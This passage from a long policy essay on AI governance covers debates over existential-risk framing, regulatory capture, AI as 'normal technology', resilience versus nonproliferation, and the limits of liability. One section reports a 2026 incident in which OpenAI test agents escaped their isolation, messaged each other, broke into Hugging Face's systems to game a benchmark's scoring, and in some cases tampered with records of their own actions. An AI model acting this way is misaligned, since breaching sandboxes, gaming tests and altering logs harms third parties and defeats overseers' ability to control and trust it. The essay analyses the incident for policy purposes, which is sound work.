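| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
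| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in Study 1 they also raised concern about immediate harm. In Study 3, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about extinction.

In Study 2, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This points towards distraction, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not repeat the result. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, although a very small fall remains possible.

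The design also made it easy for both worries to rise together. Participants could rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. The experiments also measured opinions after a single reading, while people who follow the news have heard these warnings for years. Studies 1 and 2 included questions on petitions, and Study 2 also included questions on support for AI policies, but the main article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

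Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives a better reading, treating the study as evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaving open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

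Campaigners have a different reason to doubt that extinction talk crowds out everything else, since it does not seem to move people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has failed to produce lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. The team works in advocacy and campaigning, so it has practical experience and an interest in finding messages that work. Greater concern may not increase support for a particular law.

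### Laws, money and research

O'Sullivan's evidence that extreme risks distract from present harms comes mostly from government policy. Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned discrimination and labour, but O'Sullivan observes that its strongest requirements concerned large models and future systems above a compute threshold. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce focused on extreme risks. Even the European AI Act, which addresses present harms, has a section on the systemic risks of general-purpose models.

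Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the claim by writing it out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. Technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves.
3. Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
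4. Politicians legislate for future systems.

The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of existential risk. They also note that Biden's order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill aimed at preventing catastrophes.

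Both sides describe Biden's order accurately, because it dealt with present harms but put its strictest duties on the largest models. Trump revoked all of it in January 2025. The examples from Swoboda and colleagues show that politicians kept working on present harms, but neither those examples nor O'Sullivan's can show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

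The evidence on money has the same gap. Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research. This is a loss to people whom AI harms today only if the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on them, and it might have spent it on something else, such as malaria nets. Their example about access is more telling. In 2022 a fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. A survey of the public would not detect this kind of influence over the agenda.

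Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is a serious weakness in a literature about who might control AI. But because they selected papers about existential risk, their review cannot show whether warnings about that risk reduced research on bias or surveillance. Settling the question would require tracking budgets and legislative calendars over several years and estimating what would have happened without the warnings.

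### How a rule can favour the firms it binds

The capture claim rests on fixed costs. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists, secure computers and lawyers, and may cost a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose a law requires $20 million of tests a year, and one of two large companies already spends $15 million on them voluntarily.

| | Start-up | Large company, no tests yet | Large company, already tests |
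|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $40 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Extra cost of the law | $20 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Share of revenue | 50% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

The law may ruin the start-up and could leave the large companies richer. If they keep ten cents of every dollar as profit, they earn $20 million on $200 million of sales, which is 2 percent of their total sales. A large company that starts testing therefore gains from the law if the law saves it from losing more than 2 percent of its sales to new rivals. For the company that already tests, the threshold is 0.5 percent.

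An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million would remove the burden on the start-up, but the company that already tests would still have a $15 million advantage over its large rival. Karpf suspects something close to this. He writes that Amodei has consistently called for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring the whole industry to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

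The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that Amodei's proposals would kill new companies before they can grow. This seems exaggerated for rules that apply only to frontier developers. Training a frontier model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so $20 million of tests is unlikely to keep a newcomer out. The risk to new companies would be greater if lawmakers later lowered the threshold, or if cheaper training let small firms build models powerful enough to fall under the same rules.

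### What companies have asked for

Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish capture from sincere concern: whether companies lobby for the rules, whether the rules exempt small developers, and whether the companies accept duties that would restrain them. A company trying to keep rivals out would support costly paperwork, oppose exemptions and resist giving anyone the power to stop its own work.

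SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, is a useful test because it came directly out of the civilizational framing. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it. Bareis and colleagues describe its plans for an oversight board, mandatory safety tests and legal liability. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted nearly every start-up. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. If safety law were mainly a barrier against small competitors, the largest companies should have welcomed this bill. In his veto, Newsom said the bill might burden the state's AI companies and criticized it for overlooking the dangers of smaller models.

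The industry's general record also fits the simple version of the claim poorly. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* recalls that companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation" and accuses them of abandoning those promises as politics turned against oversight. Companies that wanted regulation to protect them would have had good reason to keep asking for it. Their behaviour looks more like ordinary lobbying, in which a firm praises rules in general and fights the ones that would burden it.

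Anthropic is harder to judge. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative American website, accuses the company of seeking rules it can control. Yet the article's own outline of Amodei's five principles includes a government power to block a company's internal training as well as its releases. This power would most restrict frontier companies, including Anthropic. However, Anthropic also backed a federal bill that Charlie Bullock criticized for restricting that same power. The company's response to a stronger bill will be better evidence than either essay.

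Alberto Romero reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all welcomed Amodei's September essay, while Global Times accused him of wanting "regulatory monopolies". His competitors' support doesn't show whether the accusation is right, because leading firms would support both a cartel and a sensible rule that stopped them from racing each other into danger.

### Inspectors who work next to the staff

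Karpf's most practical criticism concerns the outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would sit beside its employees and study the same models, and he asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, would probably apply for a job at the company eventually. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud.

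The American Conservative also reports ties between Anthropic and AI evaluators. It says that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and that Dario Amodei named as a possible evaluator. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These ties don't prove that an evaluator has hidden anything, but a regulator designing the system from scratch would avoid them.

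Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, and in November Amodei asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators. Karpf's criticism does apply to the current arrangement, which is voluntary and which Anthropic can end. A law could address much of it by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators, and by limiting how soon they could work for a company they had inspected.

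### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

O'Sullivan argues that predictions of catastrophe let AI developers present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". The developers warn that the technology may destroy everyone, then say they must build it because otherwise somebody less responsible will. Citizens hear that the subject is too technical for them and that there is no time for a long debate.

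O'Sullivan cites the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and within days Altman was back and most of the board members who had removed him were gone. O'Sullivan concludes that profit mattered more than saving humanity. The episode supports his view of who held power, but it complicates the claim about authority. OpenAI's public mission was the reason a nonprofit board had formal control over the company, but the board could not make that control hold against employees and an investor with ordinary commercial leverage.

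*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) explains more exactly how technologists can end up making public decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry. They start from a distinction made by Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would hurt, and society then decides how much of that risk to accept. Society's decision sets the risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act.

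No measurement can settle the second question. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, about the risk people normally accept in everyday life. If everyone in a country of 331 million faced that risk, about 33,000 people would die each year. An engineer can calculate the deaths, but voters and their representatives should decide whether the electricity is worth them. Starr thought that experts making such decisions themselves was a sign of an autocratic society.

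People also disagree about how to add up harm. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. The number of lost days is the same, but someone who cares about what happens to each individual will consider the first case worse. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought autocracies and armies lean towards counting the total, while democracies consider both the total and the effect on individuals.

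Khlaaf and Myers West argue that governments have never agreed on a risk threshold for AI, so companies and AI safety organizations have set their own. They worry most about military use, because almost any number of errors in a targeting system can seem acceptable if losing a race to China would be a catastrophe. They also accuse the field of taking terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and using them without their strict meaning, which can make a product sound as though it has passed tests that nobody ran.

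Their argument is much stronger against people who use the danger as a reason to hurry than against those who want to stop. Scher and colleagues, for example, would tolerate far less risk than the companies do, and their treaty would take the decision away from developers. But the problem of authority remains under a treaty or a licensing law, because somebody still has to set the limits. Amodei's proposed law leaves its capability thresholds to a qualified agency, and most people who know enough about frontier models to staff such an agency have worked for an AI company or might want to.

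AI also makes Starr's division of labour harder to keep. Nuclear engineers could test valves and pumps and count how often they failed. There is no comparable record for AI takeovers, so an expert who estimates the danger for a legislature is largely offering a personal judgement, which may in practice decide the policy. Legislators can limit this influence by hearing from experts who disagree and by asking each what evidence would change their estimate.

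### When the person giving the warning stands to gain

All three claims could be true and AI could still be dangerous. A locksmith who warns about burglars profits from the warning, but that doesn't change how many burglars there are. The conclusion of the distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, is likewise only about distraction, not about whether AI might cause extinction.

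A speaker's interest does matter when their word is the main evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and that a company head would warn about a real danger nine times out of ten. If the company head would warn only one time in ten when there was no such danger, hearing the warning should raise the estimate to 50 percent. If warnings attract investors, and the company head would therefore give a false alarm six times in ten, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. The motive makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety.

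Whether extinction warnings are good for business is uncertain. Müller and Spielkamp think they are convenient, because a company loses no money over a distant catastrophe and can look responsible while avoiding blame for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. Many people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were academics or came from civil society, and did not share the executives' interests. One of Swoboda's coauthors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That is likewise a reason to check their evidence, but not to dismiss it.

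Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, advises policymakers to consider Amodei's views but remain sceptical, since he has "significant skin in the game". Karpf (2026) goes further in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, saying that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. This objection is stronger against Amodei's remedies than against his warning, because independent scientists can examine the warning, whereas every detail of a remedy, from the threshold to the choice of evaluator, shifts money between companies.

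Karpf would rather the government act without waiting for the industry's advice. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could enforce the law much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. That would help people AI is hurting now, and no company would have to design it. But liability usually comes after an injury, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe after which no lawsuit would be possible.

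## The case for governing AI as a normal technology

Lawsuits and other remedies that follow an injury are sufficient only if AI's effects arrive slowly enough for governments to see and correct what goes wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the effects will be gradual. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because both changed most of life but took decades to do it. They also think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

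They think this is the most likely course of events but admit they could be wrong. They also leave out military AI, which is much of what worries people who want national leadership.

### Why they expect change to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption begins when people and firms use the products, and it spreads only as organizations, habits and laws adapt. Even if a laboratory makes a sudden breakthrough, the economy changes only as fast as products are developed and adopted.

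Safety concerns slow those stages most where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve because they had to learn on real roads.

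Habits slow adoption even where safety is not at stake. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

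The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the idea of strict speed limits. One reason for doubt is that people had to fit the tools in these examples into existing work. An AI that could do a remote worker's whole job might require much less reorganization, since firms already know how to hire remote workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds no matter how fast AI methods improve, because they expect AI's benefits and dangers to come mainly from deployment rather than development. Much of the dispute about the events of 2026 depends on whether that assumption is right.

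### Control outside the model

People who fear superintelligence usually expect very capable systems to gain power, so they try to give the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable but would concentrate on denying it power. They borrow methods from engineering and computer security. Monitors can alert people to unusual behaviour, circuit breakers can stop a system that passes a safety limit, and under the rule of "least privilege" a program gets only the access its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon approve everything automatically, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival.

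They also doubt that a developer can build a model that nobody can misuse. A criminal may ask for a persuasive email to an employee, and the model can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud regardless of who or what wrote the message.

"AI as Normal Technology" applies the same reasoning to an AI that pursues the wrong goal by itself. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. The paper calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could determine whether it is. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.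 But the astronomers had seven years and knew what to measure, while AI researchers may get their answer too late to use it.

### One lock or many

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience means reducing harm through stronger defences and quicker recovery, while nonproliferation means limiting who can build or hold a technology, for example through export controls, licences to build powerful models or bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, Narayanan and Kapoor expect such rules to become harsher or stop working. Scher and colleagues see the same problem, so their draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips.

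Restriction also creates single points of failure. If most businesses depend on one or two approved models, a flaw in one affects everybody, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on a few companies to keep a dangerous model secret may have no other defence ready when somebody steals it. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

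A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a thousand hospitals rely on one model, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that a flaw disables it. If the hospitals split equally among ten models with unrelated flaws, the expected loss is still 20 hospitals a year, but the chance that all thousand fail together falls from 2 percent to almost zero.

Suppose the danger is a model that can help design a pandemic virus, and each company that has one faces a 2 percent risk of theft a year. With ten such companies, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18 percent. Spreading AI widely is safer when a disaster requires every system to fail, but more dangerous when one failure is enough.

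Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against biological attacks at the later steps. A terrorist with AI still needs materials and equipment, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. These controls reduce the damage a stolen model can do, but they don't remove the difference between the two cases.

They sort resilience policies into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be:

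- protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets;
- building up research and the government's technical expertise;
- direct measures such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group includes open models and competition between regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and change course if the direction of AI development changed. A funding programme is easier to reverse than the release of an open model, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

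Their last objection is that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider forecasts of AI catastrophe to be such beliefs, because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate a probability. As a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out, this argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that already exist, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

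### Speeding up the defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports resilience but takes the danger of extinction more seriously. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that work without a central authority. He looks for such technologies in physical infrastructure, protection against disease, cybersecurity, and tools that help people judge what is true.

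Clean indoor air is a good example. A filter removes an engineered virus just as well as an ordinary one, and it works without surveillance. Bostrom's freedom tags would be used to catch the person making the virus, while a filter protects people even if the police never find that person.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the general problem as supplying enough safety while technology gives people more power to improve and damage the world. Markets probably won't supply enough by themselves. A shop that filters its air also protects people its customers meet later, but those people don't pay for the filter. Defensive accelerationism therefore needs public money or generous donors, even if it needs no central control. Many tools also help both attackers and defenders, such as a program that finds security flaws, which is useful to whoever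 runs it first.

Buterin does include central control as a possible fallback. In early 2025 he suggested that if liability law proved too weak, governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare defences.

A writer in the online magazine Persuasion makes a related case against Andrea Miotti's proposed ban on superintelligence. AI that can design a deadly virus may also help to design a vaccine, perhaps even one that works against many natural viruses, so a ban could prevent both the danger and the protection. The writer argues that a ban could also deprive humanity of AI's potential help against asteroids, climate change and famine, but still wants experts to test and approve the more powerful systems.

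The vaccine example is weaker than it first appears because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, while a virus spreads by itself. How much protection people would lose under a ban also depends on its terms. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave specialized medical tools available, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would stop developers from training any large new model.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

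In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson challenged the safety half of the theory in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He accepted that AI's economic effects had been normal, but argued that models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules on what companies may sell.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered later that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They said explicitly that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. So the slow adoption that may protect jobs doesn't protect people from criminals. They rely instead on defenders keeping up with attackers.

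They also describe three features of an extraordinary intervention: it acts against harms that have not yet happened, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Amodei's proposed law would have the first feature, and also the second when the concern is misuse by customers. It would not have the third, because Congress would have to pass it.

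Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government is bad at. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily, and voters may like seeing the burden fall on the firms that created the risk. But resilience is the remedy Kapoor and Narayanan propose, so their plan depends on the same slow government, and attackers can act before it improves.

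### One cyberattack under two policies

Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use, and criminals want it for extortion. The two approaches would respond as follows:

| | Resilience | Nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Security tests and repairs for hospitals, and rewards for people who report flaws | Inspectors, chip tracking and better protection of model weights |
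| Require | Incident reports and prompt repairs | Tests and approval before release, and checks on who uses the model |
| Forbid | Breaking into hospitals, as the law already does | Open release of the model, and chip exports to some countries |
| How it fails | Criminals strike before hospitals finish their repairs | Another developer catches up, or a thief copies the model |

Defenders have gained from such tools before. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated programs have for years found security flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download these programs, they became standard for security teams, who know their own systems better than outsiders do. In the early days of the internet, however, teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect poorly defended places such as hospitals and schools to be at real risk this time.

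A short restriction can help those places if they use the time. Suppose hospitals need six months to find and repair the flaws, and an open-weight model will match a developer's new model after four months. If the developer releases its model to everybody at once, criminals have six months to attack. If it gives only defenders access at first, criminals have two months, or none if there is enough public money to finish the repairs in three. But if the restriction also keeps the model from the hospitals, they gain nothing from the four-month delay.

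Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a delay like this could help, but unlike supporters of nonproliferation, they oppose relying on restriction for years. They think a rival can match a leading model within months, so a government that wanted a longer delay would have to control open models and perhaps the publication of research.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The hardest test of the normal-technology view came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no criminal directing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. Agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to message each other and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The model mainly responsible was a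 research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents kept going partly because they misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, independently examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.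 OpenAI found that some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack wrong.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, still doesn't think people should worry about extinction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he compared the risk to that of aliens landing tomorrow. Cheating on a test is far from wiping out humanity, and the incident is more relevant to whether AI companies can control their current systems.

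### Ordinary security or stronger authority

Much of what failed was ordinary security. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the instructions and controls used in the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that much of safety depends on what is outside the model.

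Wide access to AI also helped the victim. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help fend off the attack, Justin Hendrix noted in the Tech Policy Press discussion *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*. Ticong (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that the company's CEO, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release records of what its agents did and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. The request for computing power is close to what Buterin recommends.

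Other facts count against the theory. The model had not been deployed, so the slow process by which customers learn to trust a product could not have caught the problem. OpenAI also did not shut the model down at the first sign of trouble. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff let the test continue. In early July the company made repairs after an outage, believed it had solved the problem, and carried on. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of its link to the Hugging Face breach only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed passwords and other credentials.

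OpenAI's test also harmed Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud company Modal whose system the agents entered, neither of which had agreed to take part. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the full extent of the breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents and open the worst to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

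OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Anthropic also paused some training temporarily. These pauses show that leading companies can stop part of their work when they are worried enough, but the companies chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to resume.

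On balance, the breach supports compulsory rules for internal testing, with an outside investigator who decides what to examine. These would be ordinary powers, much like those governments already have over aviation accidents. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, such rules are less extraordinary than they were before July, because the harm has now happened and the duties would fall on the kind of company that caused it. The breach is weaker evidence for a worldwide ban, because it shows that today's agents can escape careless supervision, but not whether more capable ones could escape careful supervision.

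### Adoption and AI research in 2026

The economic half of the theory has fared better. Thompson cited evidence in May that the American economy was growing at an average rate, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that looked easy to automate. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians published in November, argued that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That is a scholar's impression, not a measurement. National statistics would probably look ordinary in the first years of a much faster change, so they can't yet rule one out.

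AI's role in AI research matters more, because the theory relies on the past to predict the future, and this could make the past a poor guide. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over more of this work gradually, without a sudden moment of recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. Even then, he said, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

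The evidence on how close such a break might be is mixed. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In August, they published an essay, listed in *At a glance*, with early evidence that agents still could not do open-ended AI research. It relied on two case studies, which are too few to settle much. The finding is also compatible with Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development, since agents could speed up parts of the research even if people still had to direct it.

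A government would struggle to apply the condition "unless and until", because a gradual rise in automation and the start of a runaway process could look the same for months. Amodei would slow the process now. Narayanan and Kapoor would gather evidence and be ready to change course, which works only if someone outside the companies can see how much of the research AI is doing. Even within OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May.

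## How the framing changes the choice of policy instruments

A government that wants to know how much AI research is done by AI systems can require companies to disclose it. Disclosure is among the mildest policy instruments, the tools an authority uses to change behaviour. When a government fears for humanity's survival, that framing will usually lead it to want stronger instruments.

### From the claim to the instrument

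Most product law works after something has gone wrong. A carmaker sells a car with bad brakes, people get hurt, the victims sue, a regulator orders a recall, and the next model has better brakes. Three beliefs about AI interrupt this sequence:

1. The harm is irreversible. Rules that act after the event then lose much of their force, because a lawsuit needs survivors and a recall needs a second chance. Lawmakers have to act earlier, while a company is training a model or before it releases one.
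2. The harm is worldwide. A national rule then protects a country's citizens only if developers elsewhere are careful too, so lawmakers look to export controls and treaties.
3. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive. A law can take years to pass, so lawmakers set a threshold in advance, and a duty begins automatically when a model reaches it.

None of this makes a ban inevitable. Repairing hospital software and filtering indoor air are also preventive measures, and they restrict nobody. A national rule can have a wide effect when most frontier developers work in one country. Crossing a threshold can trigger a paperwork requirement or a prison sentence.

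People who accept all three beliefs still choose different instruments, depending on whether they think anyone can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Amodei would test models and block those that fail, while Scher and colleagues would halt development.

The same policy instrument can serve different framings. Export controls on chips can be part of a plan to stop superintelligence everywhere or a plan to build it before China does. Supporters of either plan could vote for the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill from April 2026 on exports of advanced technology to "high-risk actors".

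### Why liability deters too little

Liability is the obvious instrument for a government that doesn't know how to make AI safe. An AI company usually knows more about its product than any official. If it must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to find the best precautions by itself.

The argument for liability fails when a company could cause more damage than it is worth. Suppose a firm is worth $1 trillion and could cause $100 trillion of damage, close to a year of world output. A court could take everything the firm has and recover only 1 percent of the damage. The firm's owners therefore have a financial reason to count only 1 percent of that damage when they weigh the risk.

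Suppose that a safety measure costs $10 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of this disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. It prevents an expected loss of $100 billion for society, ten times its cost. The expected loss it prevents for the firm is only $1 billion, a tenth of its cost, so a firm that considered only money would refuse to adopt it.

Insurance covers little of the shortfall, because no insurer could pay $100 trillion either. Nuclear power raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Since 1957 the United States has capped what the industry must pay for an accident. The cap is now roughly $16 billion, paid from a shared pool, and the country relies mainly on licences and inspections for safety.

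The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strengthening liability by having courts add punitive damages for small accidents that could have been catastrophes, so that a firm pays for the larger risk while the firm still exists. In the example, the firm avoids paying for $99 trillion of the harm from a disaster. If the same careless practice is a thousand times more likely to cause a $1 billion accident than the disaster, courts would have to add $99 billion in damages for each such accident to cover the unpaid harm. If it is only a hundred times more likely, they would have to add $990 billion, nearly all the firm has.

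These sums would be hard to impose. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 99 times the compensation even in the easier case. A judge would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been. The method also works only if small accidents happen before a catastrophe does.

A rule that applies in advance gets around the ceiling differently, by punishing carelessness whether or not it leads to disaster. If the law requires the $10 billion measure and a firm that skips it loses everything, complying costs less than the expected penalty whenever the chance of detection is above 1 percent. The largest possible penalty is still $1 trillion, but the firm risks it every year it skips the measure, even if no disaster occurs.

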